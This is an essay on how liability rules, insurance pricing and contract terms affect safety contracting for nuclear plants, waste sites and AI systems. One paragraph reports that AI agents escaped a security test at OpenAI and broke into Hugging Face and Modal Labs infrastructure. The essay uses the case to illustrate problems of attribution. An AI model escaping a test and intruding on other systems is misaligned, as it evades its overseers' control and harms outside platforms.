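# How Liability Affects Contracts for Safety Work on Shared High-Hazard Systems, from Nuclear Plants to AI

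## Who pays when a safety job is followed by an accident

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. If a dangerous installation fails, the people harmed may sue the firms that inspected, repaired, secured or cleaned it up as well as its owner, sometimes for far more than those firms earned. This risk affects who bids for safety work, what bidders charge and what they agree to do, and at times it has stopped the work. In early 1994, European nuclear industry officials complained that Western companies were turning down contracts to repair Soviet-designed reactors because they feared lawsuits after an accident. While the reactors kept running, some $1 billion in loans for the repairs had gone largely untouched and finished replacement parts had not been shipped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Legal Risks Block Soviet Reactor Work*.

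### Who has a contract with whom

The main contract for a safety job may have only two signatories, but the job usually involves more parties. The operator runs the hazardous system. The safety contractor inspects, tests, repairs, secures or cleans up that system without running it, and often hands part of the job to subcontractors. Sometimes a funder, such as a foreign government or a development bank, pays for the work. Insurers sell cover to any of them. Third parties are people harmed by an accident who have no contract with anyone working on the system, such as a family living downwind.

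The American aid programme for Soviet-designed reactors had nearly all of these. *Nuclear Safety* (1994), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, describes the chain. The Agency for International Development passed money to the Department of Energy, which managed the programme through Brookhaven National Laboratory. Associated Universities, Inc. operated Brookhaven for the department, and Brookhaven picked engineering firms to do the design and inspection work.

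| Party | Usually has a contract with | In the reactor programme |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Safety contractor, its own insurer | Nuclear plants in Russia and Ukraine |
| Funder | Operator or safety contractor | US Department of Energy |
| Safety contractor | Operator or funder, subcontractors, its own insurer | Associated Universities, Inc., through Brookhaven |
| Subcontractor | Safety contractor | Engineering firms that Brookhaven selected |
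| Insurer | Whoever bought the policy | The gap: US firms wanted protection they did not have |
| Third party | None of those doing the work | People living near the plants |

In late 1993 Russia and Ukraine also agreed with the US government to reimburse it and its contractors for outsiders' claims after a nuclear accident. The engineering firms had not signed the agreement, and most American contractors believed they could not enforce it in court themselves. They would have had to rely on Washington to press the claim for them.

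Funders also worried about liability for accidents. In March 1994 the US Export-Import Bank approved a guarantee for a $317 million loan to pay for the American firm Westinghouse's work on the Temelin nuclear plant in the Czech Republic. According to a separate GAO report, some members of Congress worried about what the United States might owe after an accident. Verkaik's article *The power puzzle*, in the British newspaper The Independent, reported that Western governments and investors feared being sued for many millions.

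### How a stranger to the contract can sue

A neighbour of the plant cannot normally sue for breach of a contract that the neighbour never signed. But tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, gives people a claim against those whose carelessness injures them, even if the two sides have never dealt with each other.

When a firm performs a service, many American courts apply section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1965 summary of judge-made law. Under this section, a firm that works for a client and should recognise that the work is necessary to protect outsiders can be liable to them for physical harm caused by its lack of reasonable care. One of three further conditions must also hold: the firm's carelessness increased the risk, the firm had taken over a duty that the client owed to the outsiders, or somebody relied on the firm to do the job. *Byers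 v. Finishing Systems, Inc* (Bibas, 2026), a US federal appeals court opinion, gives examples. A repairman who fixes a shop's light carelessly can owe damages to the customer it falls on. A lift company that inspected a freight lift owed a duty of care to a man who was later hurt running it.

Safety work falls under this rule more easily than most services, because the client is buying protection for other people. Even a small contract can lead to a claim. In a 2018 case before the California Court of Appeal, a dairy had an oral agreement to pay a consultancy, HR Mobile Services, $24,000 a year for help with staffing, training and workplace safety. In August 2012 the consultancy inspected the site and held a training session that covered tractors and front-end loaders. Less than a month later, a loader killed a 19-year-old worker, and his parents sued the consultancy. The trial judge rejected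 the claim. More than five years after the death, the appeal court revived it and sent the case back, because the two sides disagreed about exactly what the consultancy had undertaken to do.

The pump maker in *Byers*, Carlisle, fared better. A fire in a paint-mixing room at a US Army depot killed two workers and badly burned a third, and the survivors and the families sued nearly two dozen defendants. By July 2026 only Carlisle remained. It had installed the pumps and sent an employee to show staff how to use them, which took between half an hour and two hours. Carlisle won because it had never promised general safety training, and a contractor's duty, Bibas wrote, "extends no further than the undertaking itself". Even so, the suit had been going since 2020. The uncomfortable implication of this ruling and the dairy case is that a firm that promises a thorough safety review takes on more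 legal exposure than one that only shows workers how to use the equipment.

Victims often sue many of the companies involved because soon after an accident they seldom know whose mistake caused it, and the operator may have too few assets to pay what it owes. A State Department lawyer told GAO that contractors on the reactor programme worried above all about American courts. Their worry makes sense, since a Western engineering firm had assets within reach of those courts and a Ukrainian power plant probably did not.

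### What the liable party owes

Under a negligence rule, a party pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The claimant has to prove that the party owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and so caused it a loss. A lift inspector is negligent if they sign the form without looking at the brakes, but not if they inspect the brakes properly and miss a hidden crack.

Under strict liability, a company can be liable even if it was careful. The best-known American example is the 1980 Superfund law on hazardous-waste sites. According to *Superfund Liability*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, meeting the industry standards of the time is no defense, and the law also covers acts before 1980. A factory that sent drums of solvent to a dump in 1975 and followed every rule then in force may still owe money if the drums leak.

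Under joint and several liability, a claimant may collect the whole sum from any one of the liable parties if the harm can't be divided among them. At a contaminated site in Arvin, California, governments had spent over $8 million on cleanup by 1998. They pursued two railroads that owned part of the land and Shell, which had sold chemicals to the business there. According to FindLaw's account, the trial court set the railroads' share at 9% and Shell's at 6%, or about $720,000 and $480,000 of an $8 million bill. An appeals court then made them liable for the full amount. In 2009 the Supreme Court restored the railroads' 9% share and cleared Shell of liability.

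Contract terms can shift these costs afterwards. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse someone for a loss. *The Art of Holding Harmless* (2019), a guide from the law firm Foley & Lardner, notes that an indemnity often covers only third-party claims and often requires the promisor to take over the legal defence as well. The Superfund law let EPA indemnify its cleanup contractors. GAO's *Superfund Contract Management Problems* explains that the agency could pay, up to a set limit, for damage that a contractor's negligent work caused.

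A hold-harmless clause works differently, because no money need change hands. ATSSA's *Indemnity Terms & Definitions* (2023), a glossary from a US road-safety trade association, defines it as one party's promise not to hold the other responsible for injury or damage that the other causes. Owners of American nuclear plants give their suppliers a waiver of this sort. If a supplier's valve fails and wrecks the turbine hall, the owner pays for the repairs. The waiver does not cover claims by the plant's neighbours.

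A liability cap, an upper limit on what a party can owe, has the same gap. An inspector who charges $50,000 might write a contract that limits the client's claims to $50,000, but someone injured off-site never agreed to that limit and can claim more. Capping strangers' claims takes legislation, such as the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the American nuclear industry owes after an accident.

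Finally, a party that has paid may try to recover the money from someone else. In nuclear law this is the operator's right of recourse against a supplier or contractor, and other fields have similar rights. The city of Richmond, California, bought 346 acres and hired a contractor, Ferry, to excavate and grade part of the land for housing. Ferry spread some of the soil around the property, and it turned out to contain paint thinner, lead and asbestos. According to the opinion on Justia, a legal database, the city sued Catellus, the successor to the company that had sold the land, for part of the removal cost, and Catellus then brought a claim against Ferry. In 1992 an appeals court let that claim go ahead. ELR's summary of the ruling, *Kaiser Aluminum & Chem. Corp. v. Catellus Dev. Corp* (1992), explains that Ferry had authority over the cause of the contamination when it happened and had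 moved hazardous waste from one place to another. Insurers can also seek reimbursement after paying a claim, through a right called subrogation, so a client's insurer may pursue a contractor even if the contractor and client are on excellent terms.

### Systems that many parties share

All of this is manageable when one fitter services one family's boiler, but it is much harder on a shared high-hazard system. Such a system is a facility or network that many parties work on or depend on, and whose failure can cause very large losses to outsiders. A nuclear reactor is the clearest example. Over 20 countries and international organisations had pledged money for work on the Soviet-designed plants, and a technical adviser to the European industry put nuclear power's share of St Petersburg's electricity at about 40%. A waste site is another example, since its past and present owners, the firms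 that produced the waste and the hauliers who chose the site may all be liable for it.

GitHub, a Microsoft service where programmers store software and edit it together, is a newer example. It had more than 180 million users and 630 million projects in late 2025, according to heise online's *GitHub* (2025). *GitHub outage disrupts developers worldwide in latest setback for Microsoft coding platform* (Bishop, 2026) reports that an outage of over three hours one morning in August 2026 also broke code review tools and automated build systems. An intruder who quietly altered widely used code could do far more damage than a three-hour delay.

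When several parties work on the same system, it is harder to tell whose work caused a failure. An Energy Department official told GAO that nobody could compare the reactors' safety before and after the American work because there was no reliable data on the Soviet equipment. After an accident, it would therefore have been hard for an engineering firm to show that its new valves had helped, or for a victim to show that they hadn't. The operator's conduct can also change after the contractor leaves. An International Atomic Energy Agency official thought that commitment to safety at Bulgarian plants had declined as Western staff left.

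Liquids mix at waste sites, and Congress wrote the Superfund law so that the government does not have to work out whose waste is whose. EPA's *What kind of liability is there for polluters under Superfund?* explains that the government has to show only that waste of the same type as the defendant's was at the site, not that the defendant's own waste escaped.

After an accident on a computer network, it can be hard to establish who was involved. In July 2026 AI agents, programs that act with little supervision, escaped from a security test at the AI company OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events over five days but still could not tell which model was attacking it, according to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*. OpenAI identified the model through its own investigation roughly ten days after the escape, according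 to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's commentary *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. The agents had also passed through the infrastructure of another company, Modal Labs, where a customer had left an entry point open. Modal's technology chief maintained that the company's own systems had not been breached. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, calls this kind of situation a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records let every participant plausibly blame another.

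Uncertainty about who caused an accident can help or hurt a safety contractor, depending on the liability rule. Under negligence, the claimant has to show whose carelessness did the damage, so missing evidence tends to protect everyone. Under joint and several liability, a defendant who wants to pay only its share has to show that the harm can be divided, so missing evidence leaves it liable for all the damages. Courts can also infer fault without direct evidence. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court may reasonably infer fault from that alone, without examining the software.

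### A small fee, a large loss and an unclear rule

A safety contractor's fee is fixed and usually modest, but its possible loss after an accident bears no relation to that fee. The Moscow Times' *Westinghouse to Take on Reactor Risk* reported that American firms on the reactor programme feared damages of billions of dollars for supplying plans or hardware. Some of that hardware consisted of fire doors and cooling valves. Fitting a fire door makes a bad plant less dangerous, but the firm that fitted it could be sued after an accident, while a rival that did no work there does not face that risk.

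Section 324A partly protects contractors. A contractor that merely failed to make things better has not increased the risk, so it does not meet the first of the three conditions for liability, but it may still meet one of the others. An inspector who has taken over the operator's duty to look for hazards, or on whom the operator relied, may owe damages for missing a danger that somebody else created. This is reasonable, since an inspector who could never owe damages would have little reason to look hard. Ryan Calo, a law professor whom Axios interviewed, argues that negligence law can push AI companies towards stronger testing much as it has in computer security. Liability encourages some care, but it is unclear how much safety work it drives away.

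How a contractor responds to liability depends largely on whether that liability is known or uncertain. It is known when the contractor can find out which rule applies, which courts would hear a claim, the maximum amount, and roughly how often such claims succeed. Even if the amount is large, the firm can include it in the price or buy insurance against it. When liability is uncertain, the firm has no figure to work with. It can decline the job, ask someone else to carry the whole risk, or limit the work to tasks that are very unlikely to hurt anyone.

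In the early 1990s, American nuclear firms had legal protection at home that they lacked in Russia and Ukraine. In the United States, a statute limited the industry's liability and plant owners waived claims against their suppliers. Russia and Ukraine had no comparable law, only a promise that the firms doubted they could enforce. But the Soviet-designed reactors were also less safe, and a firm might have refused to work on them for that reason alone.

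Evidence from insurance supports the same conclusion and has less of that problem. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1987) counted more than 100,000 American companies that generated, handled or disposed of hazardous substances, and found that few had pollution cover. Only one insurer was actively selling it, with a limit of about $12.5 million a year. Insurers' payouts in 1985 had generally been low, but past claims were a poor guide to future ones, and the low payouts did not draw other insurers into the market.

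For AI systems, even the basic liability rule is unsettled. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it remains unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices. Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers, at least if judges see the technology as socially useful, which would leave negligence as the standard. Negligence depends on what counts as reasonable care, and the norms for it are still forming. So a firm that tests an AI model today as well as anyone knows how can't be sure that a court will later find it took reasonable care.

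## How a contractor decides whether to take the job

A firm that is offered a repair on a dangerous plant has to compare what it would earn with what it might lose. The comparison fits on one line. The firm accepts if

**F − C ≥ p·q·min(H, W) + r**

F is the fee and C is what the job costs the firm, so the left side is its profit if nothing goes wrong. On the right, p is the chance of an accident during the years when the firm can still be sued over the job, and q is the chance that a court then holds the firm liable for the whole loss. H is the damage to outsiders and W is what the firm has to lose, roughly its assets. The firm's loss is limited to min(H, W), the smaller of the two, because a firm worth $100 million can't pay more than that however large the damage. The last symbol, r, is the charge the firm adds for not knowing these numbers.

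Suppose a repair costs a contractor $18 million to carry out, and the contractor charges $20 million for it. The repair lowers the chance of a major accident from 0.5% to 0.2%, and an accident would do $10 billion of damage. Expected harm, which is the damage multiplied by its chance, falls from $50 million to $20 million. The repair should go ahead because it reduces expected harm by $30 million and costs only $18 million to carry out.

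Now suppose the bidder is a large engineering group with more than $10 billion in assets, and r is zero for now. If q is 5%, its expected liability is 0.2% × 5% × $10 billion, or $1 million. Its profit is $2 million, so it accepts. If q is 50%, its expected liability is $10 million, so it refuses. It accepts when q is below 10% and refuses when q is above 10%. Even when q is 50%, a firm worth $100 million has an expected loss of at most $0.1 million, so it accepts in both cases.

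The plant and the repair are the same in every case, and only the bidder's wealth and its view of the courts differ. The formula also has no term for accidents that happen because a firm refused the job. If the large group refuses and nobody else does the work, the chance of an accident stays at 0.5%, and the group owes nothing if one happens.

### Higher bids, poorer bidders and more studies

The lowest price a firm can accept is its cost plus the right side of the formula. For the large group, that price is $19 million if it puts q at 5% and $28 million if it puts q at 50%. Two equally competent groups can therefore submit bids $9 million apart because their lawyers estimate q differently.

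The bidder whose lawyers are most optimistic about liability will tend to win the contract, so the winner has reason to worry that its lawyers underestimated the risk. Insurers call this problem the winner's curse. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, explain that the insurer with the lowest premium gets the business, and that its premium may be lowest because its experts underestimated the risk. The more uncertain the probability of a loss, the more reason each insurer has to add a surcharge. A contractor bidding for a reactor repair faces the same problem, and can either add a surcharge or decline to bid.

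The firm worth $100 million can bid as low as $18.1 million whatever its lawyers think. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a party that has $30,000 and would cause $100,000 of harm in an accident, and so treats the accident as if the harm were $30,000. A client that buys on price alone will hire the poorer firm, which may be an excellent specialist. But if the plant fails anyway, the victims can collect no more than 1% of their $10 billion from that firm.

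A large corporate group can try to limit its losses by doing the repair through a subsidiary with few assets of its own, so that W becomes the subsidiary's wealth. American courts sometimes make the parent company pay anyway, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. A group that relies on a subsidiary has therefore replaced one uncertain probability with another, the chance that a court will pierce the veil.

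Liability also affects what sort of work firms will do. Suppose the same group can write a safety study of the plant for a fee of $2 million and a profit of $0.2 million. A study touches no equipment, so assume q is 0.1%. The plant still has a 0.5% chance of an accident, and the expected liability is $50,000. Ten such studies earn the same $2 million profit as the repair, with an expected liability of $0.5 million instead of $10 million. A good repair requires a good study first, but if every contractor reasons this way, a programme could spend its whole budget on studies and leave the plants unrepaired.

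### When a higher price saves the deal

The group that puts q at 50% refuses at $20 million but would accept $28 million. The client may be willing to pay that, because any damages the contractor pays are damages the operator does not have to pay. Expected liability is therefore mostly a transfer between the two, unlike spending on steel or labor, which uses up resources.

Suppose the operator would otherwise pay for all the harm itself. Without the repair, it expects to pay $50 million. With the repair, and an even chance that the contractor would bear the loss, it expects to pay $10 million. The operator therefore gains from hiring the contractor at any price below $40 million, and the contractor needs only $28 million. In this arithmetic, changing q, the chance that the contractor bears the loss, moves both figures by the same amount. The gap between them stays at $12 million, which is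 the repair's saving minus its cost, so there is a price both would accept whatever the courts are likely to do.

The contractor adds a charge, r, for its own uncertainty, and nobody on the operator's side gains a matching amount. If r is above $12 million, no price suits both parties, even though the repair is still worth doing.

An operator that does not bear the full harm of an accident will reject a repair at a much lower price. If it has $500 million in assets, its expected loss without the repair is 0.5% of that, or $2.5 million, so it would pay no more than $2.5 million even for a repair that removed the danger completely. Shavell gives a similar example of an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses because it can lose no more than its $100 million in assets. This limit on losses leads an operator both to run too dangerous a plant and to pay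 too little to make it safer.

An outside funder may pay for repairs because it cares about the people living nearby, but funders usually have a limited budget. With $280 million, a funder can buy 14 repairs at $20 million each or 10 at $28 million each. The four plants left unrepaired at the higher price together account for $120 million of avoidable expected harm.

### What insurers charge for not knowing

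A contractor could pass the problem to an insurer, but insurers also dislike unknown probabilities, for reasons that help explain the size of r.

Dietz and Niehörster (2019), in *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance*, write the premium as the expected loss plus the cost of the extra capital the insurer must hold to survive a bad year. If models of the risk disagree, a cautious insurer gives more weight to the most pessimistic one when it sets its reserves, so it holds more capital and charges a higher premium. Models can disagree widely even about a familiar danger. Estimates of insured losses from a Florida hurricane of a size expected once in 250 years ranged from $54 billion to $151 billion.

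Suppose an insurer sells $500 million of cover for the repair. Even if q is 50%, its expected claim is only $0.5 million. But if uncertainty leads it to set aside an extra $50 million of capital for a year, at a cost of 10%, the premium rises by $5 million, which is more than the contractor's entire profit of $2 million.

Hogarth and Kunreuther tested how professionals respond to this kind of doubt. They mailed short scenarios to members of the Casualty Actuarial Society in North America, who price insurance, and 469 of them answered this one. Each had to price a one-year warranty for a computer maker, covering a part that might fail and would cost $100 per repair. Some actuaries read that experts agreed on the chance of failure. Others got the same number as a best estimate, but read that the experts disagreed and were told not to be at all confident in it. The failures were either independent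 or caused by a single manufacturing flaw, in which case all the machines would fail or none would. The researchers also varied the number of machines and the chance of failure, producing 24 versions.

They then divided the expected loss by the price each actuary quoted. A result of 1 means the price equals the expected loss, and lower results mean more expensive cover.

| Failures | Experts agree on the probability | Experts disagree |
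|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| All machines or none | 0.60 | 0.36 |

At a ratio of 0.36, the price is nearly three times the expected loss. A liability claim over a reactor most resembles that bottom right cell, because one event causes the entire loss and there is little data on its probability. Six actuaries refused to quote a price, and five of them had been given this version. Mark-ups were also larger for rarer events, with the average ratio falling from 0.72 when the chance of failure was 1 in 10 to 0.49 when it was 1 in 1,000.

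Textbook theory does not explain the difference in the bottom row. When all the machines fail together, the insurer faces a single gamble, and an insurer that maximises expected utility should care only about its average estimate of the probability. Yet the actuaries charged more when the probability was uncertain. Seventy of them wrote their reasoning on the form, and thirty of those worked out the expected loss and then gave a higher price without explanation. One actuary multiplied by 1.25 when the probability was uncertain and by 1.0 when it was known, and labelled the 1.25 a "conf factor".

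Insurance for leaking underground tanks is closer to safety work. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports a survey of underwriters, who decide whether to offer cover and at what price. The underwriters considered a tank with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, so the expected loss was $10,000. Their average answers work out to a premium of $17,500 when the probability and size of the loss were both well known, $27,000 when only the probability was uncertain, and $32,300 when both were uncertain. Only about 19% of the questionnaires came back.

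The same article describes interviews with reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. If experts disagreed about a probability, reinsurers would probably still write the policy, though they might charge more. But if they suspected they were missing important information, they tended to decline at any price. A contractor may well react the same way to a plant with poor records and a defensive operator, and refuse the job even for a larger fee.

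How large the surcharge is in practice is harder to say. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) found that American insurers would charge 25% to 30% more for house insurance when the chance of damage was estimated at between 0.5% and 2% than when it was known to be 1%. Much of that difference may come from averaging rather than dislike of the unknown, because an insurer that used the midpoint of the range, 1.25%, would also charge 25% more. The insurers also charged more for flood and hurricane cover when two advisers gave conflicting figures than when both gave the same wide range. This matters for contractors, who may get two confident legal opinions that contradict each other.

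A more recent model, in *Robust Insurance Pricing and Liquidity Management* (2025), puts the increase in the premium per unit of risk at only 4.2% to 5.6%, with a notable fall in the amount of cover sold. Competition can also hide the surcharge completely. Insurance Business' *Cyber insurers warn AI risks outpacing market pricing* describes cyber insurance premiums as flat or falling, even though insurance executives think the threat is growing more volatile. The surveys asked for hypothetical prices from people who faced no competition, so they probably overstate what insurers would charge in a competitive market. They are less informative about markets with only one or two sellers, like the one American hazardous waste firms faced in the 1980s.

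### Does liability make contractors careful?

Liability is a cost to the contractor, but it also encourages care. In Shavell's model, a party chooses how much care, x, to take, and more care lowers the chance of an accident, p(x). If an accident would cause a loss of L, the best level of care for everyone minimises x + p(x)·L. A party whose assets, y, are smaller than L instead minimises its own cost, which is roughly x + p(x)·y. Under strict liability, a party with fewer assets therefore takes less care, and one with few enough takes none.

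In the repair example, suppose that an extra round of tests would cost the contractor $1 million and lower the chance of an accident after the repair from 0.2% to 0.15%, preventing $5 million of expected harm. If q is 50%, the tests cut the large group's expected liability by $2.5 million, so it would run them. If q is 5%, they save it only $0.25 million, so it would skip them. The firm worth $100 million saves at most $25,000 and would skip them too. The liability exposure that would make the large group run the tests also makes it turn the job down at $20 million.

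In theory, a negligence rule can solve this problem. Suppose a court would treat the extra tests as reasonable care, so that a firm that runs them cannot be held liable. Running the tests then cuts q from 50% to zero. The large group spends the extra $1 million, keeps a profit of $1 million and accepts the job. Some poorer firms would also run the tests. If q stays at 50% however careful the contractor is, the tests pay off only for a firm worth at least $4 billion. If the tests remove liability altogether, they pay off for any firm worth at least $1 billion. Shavell proves more generally that a negligence rule leads some parties to take proper care when they would take too little under strict liability.

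The argument holds only if courts reliably recognise good work and the contractor knows beforehand what they will accept. If a careful firm still faces a 20% chance of losing, its expected liability is at least $3 million, and it again refuses the job at the old price. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) raises a more technical difficulty. Shavell's model treats care as effort, but the comparison between the two rules depends on whether care takes effort or money. A poor firm that spends money on tests has less left to lose in court. Shavell thought this effect was unimportant.

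There is evidence from fuel tanks that firms are more careful when they bear the cost of accidents. Some US states have funds that pay for cleaning up leaks, while in others tank owners buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) estimates that ending one state's fund and moving to private insurance reduced costly leaks by more than 20%, which prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and brought over $400 million in benefits. Private insurers gave owners financial reasons to close or replace leak-prone tanks before they failed. But the owners ran their own tanks, and an insurer can inspect a tank more easily and cheaply than it can judge the quality of a one-off reactor repair.

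Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) found that fines after the event had less effect on the behaviour of small firms in the same industry, because these firms could escape the fines by declaring bankruptcy.

Governments can try to keep judgment-proof firms out by requiring minimum assets or liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules can improve decisions about risk but may also exclude firms that should be operating. His earlier article gives the example of a chemical plant whose worst accident would cost millions but whose expected losses are $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude owners who were willing to pay the $100,000. The effect is worse for the repair. At a price of $20 million and a q of 50%, only firms worth $2 billion or less will bid, so a funder that required more than $2 billion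 in assets would have no bidders.

Compulsory insurance can also weaken the incentive to take care. Shavell describes a utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy. If its insurer cannot see how often it inspects the plant or how well it trains the staff, the utility may cut back on both, because its own $200 million is no longer at stake.

### Making business partners pay

When the party that caused the harm cannot pay, the law may hold liable the companies that did business with it. Shavell argues that this reduces risk to the extent that those companies have assets at stake and can control what the injurer does.

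*The "Polluter Pays Principle"* (Boyd and Ingberman, 1996) models a polluter, such as a waste-disposal company, that controls a danger, and customers who need its service but cannot make it safer. It compares holding only the polluter liable with two ways of making customers pay the damages it leaves unpaid. Under proportional liability, each customer pays no more than its own share, while under joint and several liability, rich customers also cover the shares of bankrupt ones.

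If all the customers are equally rich, extending liability helps. Customers can't see how careful a disposal company is, but they can see how much capital it has. A company with more capital has more to lose, so customers pay it more. Disposal companies respond by investing in both capital and safety.

Joint and several liability can work poorly when some customers are rich and others poor. A rich customer that shares a disposal site with poor ones expects to pay their share of the damages from any disaster, so it may move to a separate, more expensive site and leave the poor customers with a thinly funded operator. If one big site is so much cheaper that everybody stays, joint and several liability gives the best result of the three rules, because it puts the most pressure on the operator. If the saving from sharing is moderate, customers may split up, and the outcome can be worse than if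 only the polluter were liable. Proportional liability always beats polluter-only liability in the model, provided the operator can charge rich and poor customers different prices.

Boyd and Ingberman call these customers "contractors", but they are nearly the opposite of safety contractors. A repair firm does influence the risk, so holding it liable can improve the repair. The avoidance still carries over to safety work, because an engineering group that might have to pay the operator's share and its subcontractors' shares has good reason to stay away from operators with little money and from small partners. Those operators may also own some of the worst-maintained plants, in which case the firms with the most to lose avoid the places where their work would do the most good.

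The most important assumption is probably that the contractor controls the risk it is liable for. A contractor designing a new cooling system controls whether the system works, so liability for the design gives it a reason to get the design right. An inspector, however, may see that the operator is running the plant recklessly and have no power to shut it down. Making the inspector pay for the whole accident raises its price but does little to make it more careful, beyond prompting it to include a warning in its report, which it should have done anyway.

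The effect of a refusal also depends on which firm, if any, takes the job instead. If an equally good firm estimates a lower q and accepts, the repair is delayed by a few weeks. If a poorer firm accepts and skips the $1 million of tests, the accident chance falls to 0.2% instead of 0.15%, so the repair still removes most of the avoidable danger. The loss is large when no firm accepts and the chance stays at 0.5%.

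## What contract terms can and cannot fix

In the worked example, the large engineering group turned down a $20 million repair because it stood to earn $2 million and expected to lose $10 million in court. Before work starts, a contract can move much of that expected loss to the operator, an insurer or a government. Industries as different as oil drilling and space launch do this with similar terms. The terms work well for losses among the firms that sign them, but less well for claims by outsiders, which safety contractors fear most.

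### From the tender to the years after handover

If the operator invites bids for the repair with a draft contract that leaves open who pays after an accident, some good firms may drop out straight away. Tenders often require proof of insurance, and an insurer can't easily price a policy until it knows what the bidder might owe.

The bids that do arrive are hard to compare. One group offers to do the work for $21 million if the operator reimburses it for any claims, and another offers $24 million with no conditions. If courts would hold a contractor liable half the time, the promise to reimburse adds an expected $10 million, bringing the first bid's expected total cost to $31 million. But if the second group has few assets, the lack of conditions in its bid is worth little, because the operator would still pay for most of the damage.

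Bidders worried about liability also narrow the work they offer to do. A narrower promise brings a narrower duty to outsiders, as in the *Byers* case, so a bidder may offer to inspect twelve listed valves instead of reviewing the cooling system, and to recommend repairs instead of making them. If three contractors all write their scope this way, the pipework between their parts of the plant may be left out of all three contracts.

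The winner then has to arrange its protection before anyone can start. For American space launches, eCFR's *Financial Responsibility* (2006), part of the online edition of US federal regulations, gives the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) up to 90 days to work out how much insurance a launch needs. The launch company must normally file proof of insurance at least 30 days before it starts. A reactor repair has no such timetable if the parties are still arguing over liability, and the plant keeps running in the meantime. The repair in the example prevents $30 million of expected harm. If that benefit accrues evenly over ten years, each six months of delay costs $1.5 million.

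Subcontractors need protection too. The engineering firms in the American reactor programme doubted that they could enforce a promise one government made to another, and a welding firm may have the same doubts about an indemnity given only to the main contractor. It may ask for a separate promise, which would have to be negotiated.

Liability gives both the contractor and the operator a reason to avoid directing each other's staff on site. Ferry, the Californian grading contractor, faced a claim partly because it had authority over the work that spread the contamination. A contractor that knows this may prefer to advise the plant's staff instead of directing them. The operator's engineers may also avoid giving the contractor instructions, since doing so could make a later failure partly their fault.

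Written records can protect a contractor or count against it. Good records help a careful contractor prove it was careful, and a written warning from the contractor shows that the operator knew about a hazard. But if the contractor kept working afterward, the warning can help victims' case against it. Some firms may therefore prefer to discuss problems by phone, which leaves the next contractor with fewer records.

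Changes to the work are a particular problem. Say the crew opens a wall to replace a valve and finds a badly corroded pipe. Replacing the pipe would take two days, but it is outside the contract, so the indemnity and insurance may not cover the work. A cautious contractor will stop and ask for an amendment, which may take weeks.

At handover, the contractor wants the operator to accept the work early, because the operator then usually takes on the risk of damage to the new equipment. The operator wants to run long tests first. An unclear contract is especially dangerous during those tests, because they are often the first time the equipment operates under real conditions.

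The exposure can also outlast the job by decades. In Sweden, people injured in a nuclear accident have up to 30 years to go to court, and claims for other losses have a limit of ten years, according to *Nuclear Liability and Nuclear Liability Waiver Clauses* (Mildner and Boije, 2024). Both periods start at the accident rather than the repair, so a supplier that agreed in 2027 to reimburse the operator of a plant that runs until 2047 might still receive a bill in the 2070s. Orbital launches are much easier to insure in this respect, since the required cover generally ends about a month after liftoff.

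### Capped indemnities

The most direct remedy is an indemnity from the operator. Typically, the operator agrees to reimburse the contractor for outsiders' claims arising from the work, up to a stated sum, and the contractor agrees to report claims promptly and let the operator run the defence.

Suppose the operator in the example offers to indemnify the contractor for up to $500 million, 25 times the price of the repair. An accident would do $10 billion of damage, so the contractor could still owe $9.5 billion. Its expected liability falls only from $10 million to $9.5 million, and it still refuses the job. At a price of $20 million, it would accept only if the indemnity covered at least $8 billion.

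This operator has $500 million in assets, so it could not honour an $8 billion indemnity. After an accident it would have even less, because it would have lost its plant and would face claims of its own. An operator's indemnity is therefore weakest when the contractor needs it. Capped indemnities are far more useful for smaller accidents. If the damage came to $600 million, an indemnity capped at $500 million would cover five-sixths of it, provided the operator was still solvent.

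### Each firm bears its own losses

Offshore drilling contracts often include a mutual hold-harmless term, which makes each party responsible for harm to its own people and property even if the other party's negligence caused it. Suppose a maintenance firm on a $1 million job causes a fire that costs $2 million in injuries to its own workers and $40 million in harm to the operator's staff and platform. The firm could owe the whole $42 million without the term, but owes $2 million with it. Each side knows what its own platform or crew is worth and can insure it.

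A cross-waiver extends this arrangement to everybody on a project. The governments that run the International Space Station agreed in 1998 not to sue one another, or one another's contractors, for damage during station work, and to require their own contractors to make the same promise. If a $200,000 valve fails on a cargo craft and wrecks a $500 million laboratory, the laboratory's owner bears the loss. The waiver does not cover wilful misconduct, and injured astronauts and the families of those killed can still sue.

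American launch companies must sign similar waivers with their customers, and each signatory must pass the terms down to its own contractors. In 2012, the FAA excused SpaceX from part of this requirement for its flights to and from the station. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), the agency judged that existing agreements among SpaceX's customers already served the same purpose.

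Employees never sign these waivers, so an injured technician can still sue another company on the project. The technician's employer must then reimburse that company. This works for a known group of people with known employers, but it can't protect companies from claims by a family living downwind, because no company on the project employs them.

### One policy for the whole project

An American launch company buys one policy for claims by outsiders, which also protects its customer, the federal government and every contractor and subcontractor on the launch. If one firm breaks the policy's terms, the others keep their cover. The insurer must pay even if the launch company has stopped paying its premiums, and it generally gives up its right to recover the money from the protected firms.

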